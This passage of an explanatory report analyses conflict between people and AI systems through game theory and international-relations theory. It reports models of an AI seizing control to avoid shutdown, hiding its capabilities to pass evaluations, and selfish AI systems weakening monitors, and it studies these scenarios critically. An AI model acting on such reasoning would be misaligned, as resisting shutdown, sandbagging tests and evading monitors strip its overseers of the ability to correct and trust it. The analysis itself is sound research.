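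A small amount of distrust can spread. Suppose 5 percent of governments would attack an AI system whatever it did. An AI system that tolerates at most a 4 percent risk of attack would then strike first. If a tenth of AI systems strike for this reason, governments face a 10 percent risk, and those that would have tolerated 5 percent but not 10 strike too. That raises the risk for the remaining AI systems, so more of them may attack. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap and show that under some conditions every party ends up attacking, even though nearly all of them would prefer peace. Talking or sending signals of good intentions that are hard to fake can help, but in general only a binding treaty prevents the trap.

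The trap arises only if striking first gives a large enough advantage. Suppose two evenly matched sides each have a 0.65 chance of winning if they attack first, and war destroys a fifth of the resource they are competing for. Each can expect 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the resource from a surprise attack, so each needs at least that share to stay peaceful. Those shares add up to more than the whole, so at least one side will always be tempted to attack. If striking first raised the chance of winning only to 0.6, each side would need 0.48, and an equal split would satisfy both. An AI system that could disable its opponents' computers in minutes might gain a great deal by moving first, and so might people who could cut its power before it noticed.

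Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often enough, by itself, to cause a war. European leaders held extreme views about this advantage in July 1914, but even they did not reason that one side would attack however they settled their disputes. They had also lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other problems harder to solve, by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

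Fear of a power shift and fear of unknown motives call for different remedies. If researchers could read an AI system's goals and show that it wanted only safety, they could do much to end a security dilemma. This would help less in the two-period example, where people already know what the AI system wants and fear what it will be able to demand. Reading its goals would help there only if the system turned out to want less than it would be strong enough to take.

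### Whether the rising side's aims matter

International relations theorists disagree about how much a rising power's aims matter. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that they matter little, a view called offensive realism. No world government protects states from one another, every great power can harm the others, and none can be sure what the others intend now or will intend later. He concludes that even a state that wants only to survive should gain as much power as it safely can, and ideally dominate its region.

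According to power transition theory, which goes back to A. F. K. Organski's *World Politics* (1958), war is likely when a rising power catches up with the leading state and dislikes the rules that the leader has made. A rising power that is content with those rules can overtake the leader peacefully. Goldstein mentions trade as one source of contentment, since a rising power that profits from its dealings with the leader has less reason to renegotiate them. In this theory, the rising power usually starts the war, whereas in a preventive war the declining side attacks.

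Offensive realism implies that giving AI systems good aims would not be enough to prevent conflict. People could not verify those aims and would have to prepare for the worst, and a well-meaning AI system would have to prepare in response. Power transition theory implies that an AI system could become stronger than people without a war if it were satisfied, either because its goal was satiable or because it valued people's control over their own affairs.

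The two-period example suggests that power transition theory is closer to the truth, provided that people can form a reasonable estimate of the system's aims. People attacked because they expected a share of only 0.16 next decade, and they would not have attacked if they had expected 0.28. If they think there is about a 35 percent chance that the AI system will be satisfied and leave them half the resource, their expected share rises to 0.28. People therefore don't need the certainty about an AI system's aims that offensive realism seems to require. They would need more confidence if the future were longer or if a dissatisfied system would leave them nothing.

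In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war. He calls this danger the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta.

Critics object to how Allison chose his cases. It is not always clear that one side was rising and the other ruling. Japan, for example, was far weaker economically than the United States when it attacked in 1941. A list of famous rivalries also tends to miss peaceful transitions, because historians have less reason to write about them. If Allison had overlooked eight of these, the share of transitions that ended in war would fall from 75 percent to 50 percent. And a war that followed a shift in power may have had other causes.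 The count makes it plausible that power transitions are dangerous, but it does not justify putting the chance of a war with AI at 75 percent.

Individual cases are more informative about causes. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, and they could not have relied on a Russian promise to show restraint in the Balkans once Russia was stronger. But they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon therefore thinks that fear of decline made them more willing to risk a war but did not cause it alone, and Levy reaches a similar view about preventive motives in general. Some preventive attacks are much more limited than a war. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to keep Iraq from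 developing nuclear weapons. A strike on a single data centre might resemble that raid more than the war of 1914.

### When an AI system would strike first

An AI system that people might shut down has its own reason for fear. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when such a system would do better to seize control. The system earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs. At each step, people shut it down for good with probability *p*. It values each step's reward at γ times the one before, where γ is its discount factor. If it cooperates indefinitely, it can expect

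1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

If it confronts people at once, it pays a cost *C*, loses that step's reward, and then runs for ever without any risk of shutdown. That is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − *C*

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth 50.25 and confrontation is worth 99 − *C*. The system therefore does better by confronting people if *C*, the reward it loses by doing so, is below 48.75, or about 49 steps' worth. A less patient system, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10 percent risk of shutdown per step, would confront people only if *C* were below about 3.7.

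The model assumes that confrontation always succeeds, which suits a high-power system but not a moderate-power one. If a failed attempt leaves the system with nothing, it would need a success rate of at least 50.25 / 99, or about 51 percent, even if confrontation had zero cost. The table gives the required success rate for other risks of shutdown, with the discount factor still at 0.99. All the numbers except 50.25 were calculated for this report from Saklakov's formulas.

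| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Chance of success needed if confrontation costs nothing | Chance needed if it costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 90.99 | 92 percent | Not worth it even if certain |
| 1 percent | 50.25 | 51 percent | 71 percent |
| 10 percent | 9.17 | 9 percent | 29 percent |

Of the factors in the table, the risk of shutdown matters most. If people will almost certainly leave an AI system alone, it should attack only when it is nearly sure to win, but if it expects an early shutdown, it has little to lose. The figures illustrate why Saklakov describes the relationship between people and AI as a kind of security dilemma. When people grow nervous and become readier to use the off-switch, they also make a desperate attack more attractive to the system.

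Saklakov's general conclusions go further than his model supports. He claims that a misaligned system will almost always have reason to seize control, relying on Turner's theorem about keeping options open. Yet confrontation leaves the system worse off in four of his six worked examples, because the penalty for confrontation is too large or the system gives too little weight to the future. His proof that an aligned system never confronts people is true almost by definition, since he represents alignment as an enormous penalty for confrontation.

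He also concludes that no stable peace is possible if the system would lose nothing by confronting people, since they would foresee this and shut it down first. But his model leaves out bargaining. People could offer to cut the risk of shutdown from 1 percent to 0.1 percent in return for closer monitoring, which would raise the value of cooperation from 50 to 91. The earlier difficulty would remain with the roles reversed, because the AI system would have to trust people to keep their word, and people would give up some of their protection.

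The model also holds the system's strength constant. If its chance of success were instead 30 percent now and 90 percent ten steps later, confronting people now would be worth 0.3 × 99 = 29.7 at zero cost, while cooperating for ever would be worth 50.25. Cooperating for ten steps and then confronting them would be worth about 82, even allowing for the risk of shutdown in the meantime. A system in this position would cooperate now whatever it planned to do later, and people who understood its position would have a reason to act against it before it grew stronger.

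## Whether trade, dependence or law would keep the peace

An AI system that expects people to shut it down has little to lose by attacking them, and people who foresee the attack have a reason to shut it down first. Salib and Goldstein think today's law makes this problem worse. An AI system is its owner's property, so it can't own anything, make a binding deal or sue anyone who damages it. They propose giving capable AI systems the right to do all three, mainly to keep humans safe.

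### The game under today's law

In their model, each side can either attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means anything that would stop people from pursuing their goals. Attacks are all-out because a limited attack would leave the opponent able to strike back. For example, an AI that killed one chief executive to avoid a shutdown would face reprisals from many other people.

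In each cell of the table, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is people's.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever people do, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off.

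Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs, not their size. In particular, attacking a peaceful opponent must be worth more than peace. If people could destroy so much during an attack that the AI would gain only 2,500 from it, the AI would do better to hold back whenever it expected people to do the same. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit the situation. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That makes it a good test of a remedy, but it does not show that people and AI systems are in one.

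People are more likely to attack than the table suggests, because companies own AI systems. A company that shuts down a misaligned system gets the whole benefit of replacing it but shares the risk of retaliation with everyone who might take the company's side. The company may therefore shut the system down even when waiting would be better for people as a whole.

### Why punishments and protections fall short

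The threat of legal punishment would not deter an AI system from misbehaving if it already expects people to delete it, because a fine or a criminal sentence would leave it no worse off.

Another response is to protect AI systems from the worst treatment, for example by banning their deletion. Salib and Goldstein suppose that people would then make the AI work almost entirely for them, leaving it with 1,500 and themselves with 3,500. The AI would rather obey and get 1,500 than rebel and get 1,000, and people would rather have 3,500 than the 3,000 they get by leaving the AI alone. Oddly, this peace depends on people continuing to exploit the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

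The arrangement is also fragile. The AI will obey only if it gets more than 1,000, and people will prefer exploiting it only if they get more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. The AI also has good reason to doubt that people would keep the protections in force, because whatever the protections give the AI comes out of people's share.

### How contracts change the game

A contract not to fight would be worthless, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein suggest ordinary contracts instead. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. A court could enforce that deal and later ones like it.

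Without a court, even a small sale can be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose honest trade is worth 3 to each side and no trade is worth 1. A cheat who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the other side with nothing, so each side expects the other to cheat and they don't trade. If a court makes the cheat pay damages and costs, cheating is worth only 2, and both sides do better by keeping the deal.

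A side can attack only once, and a successful attack gains it 5,000. Each trade gains both sides only 3, but after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001. If both expect to keep trading for longer than that, each does better to leave the other intact. People also have a reason not to revoke the AI's rights, because they would lose the future trades.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals required. But if an AI discounts later deals enough, no number of them will be sufficient. If each deal is worth δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, the total never passes 3,000. The proposal therefore works much better if deals are frequent. With a thousand deals a day, even an impatient AI would value each deal about as much as the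 one before, but with one deal a year it would need extraordinary patience.

Making trade more valuable than attack also doesn't remove the danger of mutual attack. An AI that expects people to attack still does better to attack too. Suppose lasting trade is worth V to the AI, and it thinks the chance that people will trade peacefully is q. It should trade only if

qV > 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q)

If V is 5,100, the AI must be about 91 percent sure that people will not attack. If V is 6,000, it need only be 50 percent sure, and if V is 10,000, about 17 percent. Rights that made trade barely better than attack would therefore help little unless each side trusted the other. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law can also build trust, because granting rights publicly would show AI systems that people understood the gains from trade and meant to pursue them.

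Contracts would be of little use to an AI without other rights. If an owner could confiscate the computing time an AI had earned, the AI would gain nothing by earning it. If anyone could destroy the AI without paying for the damage, offers to it would amount to threats. The article's historical example is the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants could not recover loans from its prisoners, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant.

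Corporations already hold these rights, although they are not human and their goals often conflict with people's. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems the right to copy themselves freely or to improve themselves, because either could quickly change the balance of power. They would also withhold broad privacy rights, which would let a system build up its strength unseen.

There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where the two groups have a long history of trade. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of states also link trade with peace, though a sizeable minority find the opposite. But all of this evidence comes from trade between humans. Advanced AI might be able to copy its own workforce in minutes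 and do without human labour, which none of these trading partners could do.

### Objections to giving AI systems rights

The most serious objection is that rights would let AI systems grow rich enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein reply that the danger depends on whether winning would be worth more to the systems than continued trade. They would also make the rights conditional on an AI not using its wealth to become more dangerous. They concede that rights could add to the danger from a system that needed only a few more resources to threaten people. But they argue that such a system could get those resources without rights, by persuading people to help it or by copying itself across the internet. This last reply is weaker, because opening a bank account is much easier than escaping from a data centre.

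They also claim that trade avoids the problem of a rising power, because it creates value instead of transferring it. Whether trade avoids the problem depends on how much value it creates. In the earlier example, in which people attacked because their chance of winning would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, attacking was worth 1.28 to them and peace at most 1.16. Even if people kept the whole gain from trade, it would have to add at least 0.12 to the first decade's resources to make peace worth as much as attacking.

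Other objections concern the law itself. Some theorists of international relations hold that law barely restrains states, since nobody can enforce it against them. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI companies, judges and police officers do live under enforceable law and will go on treating AI systems as property until that law changes. Another objection is that if trade with AI systems is so valuable, people will find ways to trade without new laws. Salib and Goldstein doubt that strangers in a vast economy could settle disputes informally, as neighbours in small communities often do.

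The companies that own AI systems would have the most to lose from letting AIs make their own contracts. A contract between an AI and a hospital might benefit both, but the AI would spend fewer hours working for its owner, who now receives everything it produces. Trade can make people richer on average while making the most powerful opponents of reform poorer, so reform is probably harder politically than it appears in a game with a single human player.

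The proposal is meant only for the moderately powerful systems described earlier. Salib and Goldstein think these could include an AI that was better than people at every task, because it might still want to hire people.

### Comparative advantage

Their example is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant. The accountant gives up less by doing the return, which is the comparative advantage that Noah Smith's case for human jobs relies on.

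The same can be true of an AI and a person who both write programs and repair servers. Suppose the AI is better at both.

| | Programs in an hour | Or repairs in an hour | Programs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| **Person** | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

If they trade three programs for each repair, both gain. In an hour, the person does two repairs and receives six programs, instead of writing one. The AI gives up six programs but saves the time two repairs would have taken it, in which it can write 20. If the AI became ten times faster at writing programs and no faster at repairs, it could write 100 programs in the time one repair takes it, so it could give the person many more programs per repair and still gain.

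But the price of a repair could settle anywhere between half a program and ten. If many people compete to do the repairs, it may fall close to half a program. At half a program per repair, a person who did 16 repairs in an eight-hour day would earn eight programs, no more than they could have written alone.

Comparative advantage also doesn't ensure that wages are enough to live on. The AI would trade at most 160 programs for 16 repairs. Suppose that energy limits the AI's work, and that the energy needed to grow a person's daily food would let it write 200 programs. The AI would then do better to use that energy itself and carry out its own repairs. Under the theory, willing trade leaves both sides better off than no trade, but people who no longer have land to farm can't fall back on working alone.

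As in Smith's argument, people would be safer if the AI were short of chips rather than energy. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might help build fusion reactors, which would leave chips as the main shortage. This is possible, but an AI that could solve an energy shortage might also solve a chip shortage or build robots to replace human repair workers.

### Why a stronger AI might not take everything

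Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, also starts from comparative advantage. He considers an AI that is far stronger than people, cares nothing for them and wants what they have. In his example, the AI makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people produce. If people can punish theft, and doing so leaves them better off than tolerating it, the AI will expect punishment and buy the zinc. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish.

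It might still hold back if people could move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI. Suppose it could seize 10 tonnes of zinc this year, after which people would leave and it would get only 2 tonnes a year. If it took 6 tonnes a year, they would stay. Thompson calls the resulting competition a "market for theft". The AI takes the smaller amount every year if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what it gets in the first year if it seizes everything, s is what it gets each year after that, and T is what it gets each year if it takes less. The discount factor δ now applies from one year to the next. With these numbers, δ must be at least 4/8, or 0.5.

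This protection depends on the rivals staying rivals. If the rivals were copies of one system, or agreed to divide the world between them, people would have nowhere better to go. The protection also depends on people being able to take their productive capacity with them when they leave, which is easier for engineers than for farmers.

Thompson argues that people might avoid losing everything even under a single AI. If the AI seizes all they produce, they have little reason to produce more than they must, so a patient AI would tax them instead. He borrows this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a ruler with a lasting claim on his subjects' output has an interest in their prosperity. The same inequality determines whether the AI holds back, except that later output falls because people stop producing rather than because they leave. An AI might bind itself to a fixed tax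 rate so that people would invest more.

Thompson expects an AI that can keep backups of itself to be patient, and warns that training AI systems to ignore the distant future could backfire. But in Saklakov's model of shutdown, a patient AI had more reason to seize control because it cared more about the years it could run afterwards. A short-sighted AI might be less likely to take power, but more destructive if it did.

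Even an AI with no long-term interest in people can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet. If people expect it to take whatever they produce, they can choose to produce only enough to live on. The AI may then do better to pay in advance for a larger delivery. Thompson adapts this argument from research on traders and bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. Suppose an immediate delivery would be worth 5 to the AI and leaving people alone would be worth 4. It would then pay in advance if it valued a later delivery at least 80 percent as much as an immediate one.

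By refusing to produce, workers can protect their future work better than their existing property, because an AI could still seize a mine or a field. They would also have to hold out together, even if the AI threatened them one at a time. Thompson assumes that the AI gains more by ignoring people who live at subsistence level than by robbing them, which would be false if it wanted the land they lived on.

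Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, happens only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He accepts that even a patient AI might enslave people, and argues only that it would have reason to keep them healthy and educated if that made them more productive.

### An AI that cannot trust its helpers

The economist Joshua Gans gives a different reason for restraint in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). As Thompson summarises the argument, an AI that wanted to seize all resources might have to delegate the work to other AI systems, and it might choose not to attempt the seizure if it could not be sure of controlling them.

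Suppose an AI has 10 units of resources and could build a helper able to seize another 20. A loyal helper would leave it with 30 units, and a disloyal one would take everything. The AI should build the helper only if the chance of loyalty is above one in three. Its own developers would have faced much the same problem when they built it.

This reason for restraint would disappear if the AI could do the work itself or use copies that reliably shared its goals. It would also weaken if AI systems got better at controlling other AI systems. Thompson sets this reason aside by assuming that his AI is strong enough to control any helpers. Gans's argument therefore applies best to a system that can build powerful agents but cannot yet predict what they will do.

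### When people stop being needed

Mohseni asks whether a peaceful bargain would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI, which is a harder test than survival. Bargaining doesn't guarantee this, because a party may accept any deal better than what it would get if talks failed, and a powerful rival can make that alternative worse. If failed talks would leave a city with half of what it had, an AI with enough bargaining power could hold it to a deal worth about the same. This is true even if the AI still needs the city's technicians, unless it has to pay them more than that to keep them working.

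In Mohseni's model, people start with one unit of resources and then divide it with an AI. AI also makes the resources people keep more productive. If it makes them four times as productive, people need only a quarter of the original unit to be as well off as before.

An AI that doesn't care about people would give them resources only to keep its own production going. If it could produce 60 percent as much without them, it would give up at most 40 percent of the resources to keep their help. People who need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before could still do well. Once the AI could produce 75 percent or more without them, it would no longer give them that much.

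This limit depends on how well an AI could manage without people. Greater capability alone does not change it, because an AI that is ten times as productive gains ten times as much from human help but also loses ten times as much output with each unit of resources it gives away.

The ability to do damage gives people some leverage too. If the AI no longer needs them, they must be able to destroy more than a quarter of its potential output to secure a quarter of the resources. Destroying 5 units would cost an AI that could produce 10 half of its output, but one that could produce 100 would lose only a twentieth. As the AI became more productive, people would have to be able to do more damage to keep the same leverage.

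### How much the AI would have to care

Once people have no leverage, only the AI's concern for them can keep them as well off as before. Mohseni represents this concern with a number α (alpha) between 0 and 1. The AI gives weight α to people's welfare and weight 1 − α to its own output. At full independence, it leaves people the share x that they need only if

α > κx / (κx + b)

Here κ (kappa) is the AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources, and b is people's welfare before AI, about 0.632 on the model's scale.

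Suppose people need a quarter of the resources. At capability 10, leaving them that quarter reduces the AI's output by 2.5 units, so α must be at least about 0.80. At capability 100, it reduces output by 25 units, and α must be at least about 0.98. In the same model, these minimums rise to about 0.87 and 0.99 if the AI has all the bargaining power.

The required weight rises because the resources become more useful to the AI while people's need for them stays the same. It doesn't have to rise if people also get better at using resources, as these figures from Mohseni's formula illustrate.

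| AI capability | Minimum α if people always need a quarter | Minimum α if the share people need shrinks as capability grows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 (people need a quarter) |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.80 (people need a fortieth) |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.80 (people need a four-hundredth) |

The middle column reflects Mohseni's assumption that the AI's goals are insatiable and that extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to what people gain from them. The results in the last column are more encouraging, but they hold only as long as people's needs keep shrinking. The exact values depend on the units used for output and welfare, so an α of 0.98 doesn't mean that developers must make an AI 98 percent kind.

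Mohseni assumes that as AI grows more capable, it will depend less on people, bargain harder, and become less vulnerable to them and more able to harm them. Each assumption is plausible, but none has to be true. A capable AI might still depend on people if new tasks kept appearing that only people could do. And if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people, they would keep what they had, even if it neither needed nor cared about them.

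### Competition and selection among AI systems

Competition between AI systems for human workers would help people only to a limited extent, because no system would pay workers more than they added to its output. In Mohseni's model, if an AI could manage 95 percent as well without people, people would get at most 5 percent of the resources, even if several systems bid hard for their work.

Competition between people makes matters worse. If an AI can buy the same labour from any of several groups, they will undercut one another until each gets no more than its disagreement point. A group that controls something scarce, such as the chip supply, does much better. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even without any goodwill from the AI, that group stays better off than before until the AI can do 92 percent as well without people. To stay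 better off, the rest of the population already needs an α of 0.81 when the AI can do half as well without them. Much of this gap comes from his assumption that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict, but the example shows how a small group could keep its leverage while most people lost theirs.

Even if developers built an AI that cared enough, less caring versions might spread. Suppose AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A caring version leaves people a quarter of its resources, while a selfish one leaves them nothing. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 40 percent of their resources, selfish systems lose 20 percent on average. That is less than the quarter caring systems give up, so the selfish systems grow faster. If the monitors take 60 percent, selfish systems lose 30 percent on average, and the caring systems grow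 faster.

If the monitors are AI systems drawn from the population they watch, selfish systems weaken enforcement as they spread. In this example, selfish systems die out if they start below about 17 percent of the population and take over if they start above it. A single caring AI would not solve the problem either, because the others could rely on it to support people while they kept their own resources and outgrew it. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the AI population.

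This result depends on selfish systems growing faster when nobody punishes them. Developers decide which systems to copy, and customers can refuse to use ones that behave badly. Mohseni counts both as penalties. These penalties may be strong while people control the servers and pay the bills, but they would have little effect on an AI that had its own servers and no customers.

### Horses and the limits of ownership

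Some very unequal partners in nature stay together. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria and have lived inside other cells for more than a billion years. Mohseni replies that such partnerships last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. The number of horses and mules in the United States also fell steeply once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

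Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people start with nearly all the world's property and with governments that can protect it and tax AI. They might live on rent and dividends long after their labour had lost its value, which is why some economists put more hope in law than in jobs.

Mohseni asks who would enforce those property rights against an AI that people could no longer punish. If another AI enforced them, people would depend on that AI's concern for them, while a constraint inside the first AI would be a form of alignment. He similarly argues against Salib and Goldstein that rights to contract support peace while trading with people is worth more to an AI than seizing their property, but that the gains from trade shrink to nothing as the AI stops needing people.

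### What divides Thompson and Mohseni

Thompson and Mohseni both consider AI systems that feel no concern for people, but they reach very different conclusions, partly because they use different standards. If an AI taxed people at 60 percent forever and left them poorer than before, Thompson would say people had avoided the worst outcome, while Mohseni would say the partnership had failed.

The more important disagreement is whether people would still produce something the AI wanted. Thompson assumes they would, because a superintelligence might have better uses for its processing power than producing zinc. Mohseni accepts that this could be true while the AI depends on people, but expects that dependence to end.

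Thompson's inequality shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose the AI could seize property worth 10 today, after which people would produce nothing more. It holds back only if δ is at least 1 − T/10, where T is what it can take from their output each year. The minimum δ is 0.4 if T is 6, 0.9 if T is 1, and 0.99 if T is 0.1. The less people produce relative to what they own, the more patient the AI must be to leave them in place. If it could produce more than they do with the land and energy they use, it would have no reason to keep them, however patient it was.

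Two of the safeguards on Thompson's list, moving to a rival and living under a patient ruler, therefore work only while people's output is worth more to an AI than the resources they use. The threat of punishment might still protect people who produced nothing, as long as they could do enough damage to the AI's servers or power supply. Thompson is right that great strength and indifference to people are not enough to make an AI take everything, but his list of conditions leaves out the possibility that an AI would gain more by replacing people than by ruling them.

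For now, people still build the chips, run the power stations and replace the broken servers, so the premise holds. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of this work still needs people, as well as how capable AI systems are. A highly intelligent system that needed human miners and technicians would have more reason to keep a bargain than a less intelligent one whose robots could do those jobs.

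## Whether perceived power matters apart from resources

Perceived power, meaning what others believe a party can do, can change how a dispute ends even if everyone's resources stay the same. For example, people can protect themselves by threatening an AI system's servers or power supply, but only if the system believes the threat. Even a good plan for cutting the power to a data centre won't deter a system that doesn't know about it or expects it to fail.

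It is hard to deny that false beliefs about power can cause fights, but people often confuse this with two bolder claims. One is that a reputation for strength helps its holder get things, so it can be worth fighting to keep. The other is that people, and perhaps AI systems, want high rank for its own sake. If false beliefs cause fights, better information should prevent some of them. If a reputation is valuable, both sides have a reason to distort that information. If both sides want to be first for its own sake, no division of resources will satisfy them both.

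### How a belief becomes power

Hobbes writes in *Part I* of *Leviathan* that "Reputation of power, is Power", because people who need protection attach themselves to whoever seems able to give it. If a hundred frightened neighbours join a man because they think he is strong, their support makes him stronger, so their belief becomes partly true. An AI system could benefit in the same way if companies that expected it to dominate its market gave it contracts, data and access to their machines.

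Hobbes treats a man's worth as a price that the buyer sets. An able commander is worth a great deal when war is near and much less in peacetime. He also calls the sciences "small Power", because only someone who has learned a science can recognise it in another person. The same limit would apply to an AI system, since few officials could judge whether it could take over a power station's controls. An army can parade its tanks and still use them afterwards, but a public demonstration by the AI system would show the station's operator which flaw to fix.

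Even if an AI system has no followers, an opponent's belief about its strength changes what the opponent will concede. Suppose that a fight over a city's electricity would destroy a fifth of the supply. If the city puts the AI system's chance of winning at 0.3, it will give up at most 44 percent of the supply to avoid the fight. If it puts the chance at 0.6, it will give up at most 68 percent. The AI system could therefore gain up to 24 percent of the supply by changing the city's estimate, without adding any servers.

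The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and end when the fighting has brought them to agree. On his view, war is a very destructive way of measuring strength. Goldstein, who draws on Blainey in discussing rival estimates, gives the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 as an example of a far too confident attacker. An even balance of power need not be peaceful, partly because two near-equals can easily disagree about which is stronger. Agreement about strength doesn't guarantee peace either, because a side that correctly expects to grow weaker may still attack.

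### Looking strong and looking weak

A party gains by looking strong when its opponent would respond to strength by conceding or keeping away, and by looking weak when the opponent would respond to strength by attacking early or building better defences. Whether strength deters or provokes depends partly on whether the opponent is thinking about the present or the future.

In the earlier two-decade example, people attacked because they put the AI system's chance of winning at 0.2 now and 0.8 next decade. With the same payoffs, they would have kept the peace if they had put either its present chance at 0.3, because attacking would have been too risky, or its later chance at 0.6, because they would have had less to fear. A rising party is therefore safest when others think it is strong enough to hurt an attacker today but unlikely to get much stronger. That impression is hard to give, because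 people who see an AI system do a month's work in a day will expect the next version to do more.

Choosing whether to appear strong or weak is harder when there are several audiences. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept weapons inspectors out. The uncertainty about Iraq's weapons that might have deterred Iran also helped bring about the American invasion of 2003. An AI system might likewise want rival systems to think it is powerful and regulators to think it is harmless. The company that owns it has a similar problem with investors and regulators, though the company can speak to them separately.

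An AI system that passes for weak will also get poor offers. If its true chance of winning is 0.6, it can expect 48 percent of the electricity from a fight, but a city that puts the chance at 0.3 will offer at most 44 percent. The system must then reveal its strength, accept less than it could expect from fighting, or fight. Concealment that prevented an attack this year could therefore cause a war later over the terms of a deal.

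### Why a capable system might hide its ability

Mohseni models this temptation as a game in which people test an AI system and then either halt it or let it continue. Suppose that one in five highly capable systems is misaligned. People get a payoff of 1 from letting a weak system continue, 5 from a highly capable aligned one, and −30 from a highly capable misaligned one. If they know only that a system is highly capable, their expected payoff from letting it continue is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2, so they halt it.

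A capable system that would rather continue therefore has a reason to fail the test on purpose. Hiding its ability is worthwhile if

(1 − η)V > ζ

where V is what continuing is worth to the system, η (eta) is the chance that evaluators see through the concealment, and ζ (zeta) is the cost of hiding. If V is 10, ζ is 2 and evaluators catch half of all attempts, hiding is worth 5 − 2 = 3, while an honest result is worth nothing because people would halt the system. To remove the incentive, evaluators would have to catch at least 80 percent of attempts.

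Aligned systems have slightly more reason to hide their abilities than misaligned ones, because they share the same reason and also value the good they could do for people by continuing. Both kinds therefore hide, so one in five of the systems caught hiding is misaligned, the same proportion as among capable systems in general. People who catch a system hiding its ability learn that it is capable, but nothing new about its aims.

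The result holds only if highly capable systems are not too common. With these numbers, people keep trusting a low score as long as no more than half of all systems are highly capable. If a fifth of systems are highly capable, concealment reduces people's expected payoff from 0.8 to 0.6 per system, because they unknowingly let some capable systems through. If more than half are, Mohseni's game has no equilibrium in which each kind of system sticks to one behavior.

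Concealment is feasible, at least in a simple form. Mohseni cites experiments in which researchers got language models to underperform deliberately on tests of ability. The assumption that an aligned system would be willing to deceive its testers is more doubtful. Mohseni defines alignment as caring about people's welfare, which is compatible with lying to them for their own good. Developers could instead train a system to answer honestly even when doing so led to its shutdown. If every aligned system behaved like that, only misaligned systems would hide, so concealment would be very strong evidence of bad aims.

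Mohseni advises against halting systems based on capability alone. If people also looked for evidence about a system's aims, and let well-behaved capable systems continue, an aligned system would have something to gain by showing what it could do. But aims are harder to test than abilities. A government that could measure only ability would have to choose between halting systems that were mostly safe and giving all of them a reason to hide their abilities.

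### Fighting for a reputation

Reputation and status are easy to confuse. The political science paper *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) defines a reputation as a belief about someone's traits or likely behaviour, based on what they have done before. A reputation for resolve, for example, is a belief that someone will not back down in a certain kind of dispute. Status is a position relative to some comparison group, and it affects who defers to whom. Someone can therefore have a fearsome reputation but low status, as a gangster might among judges.

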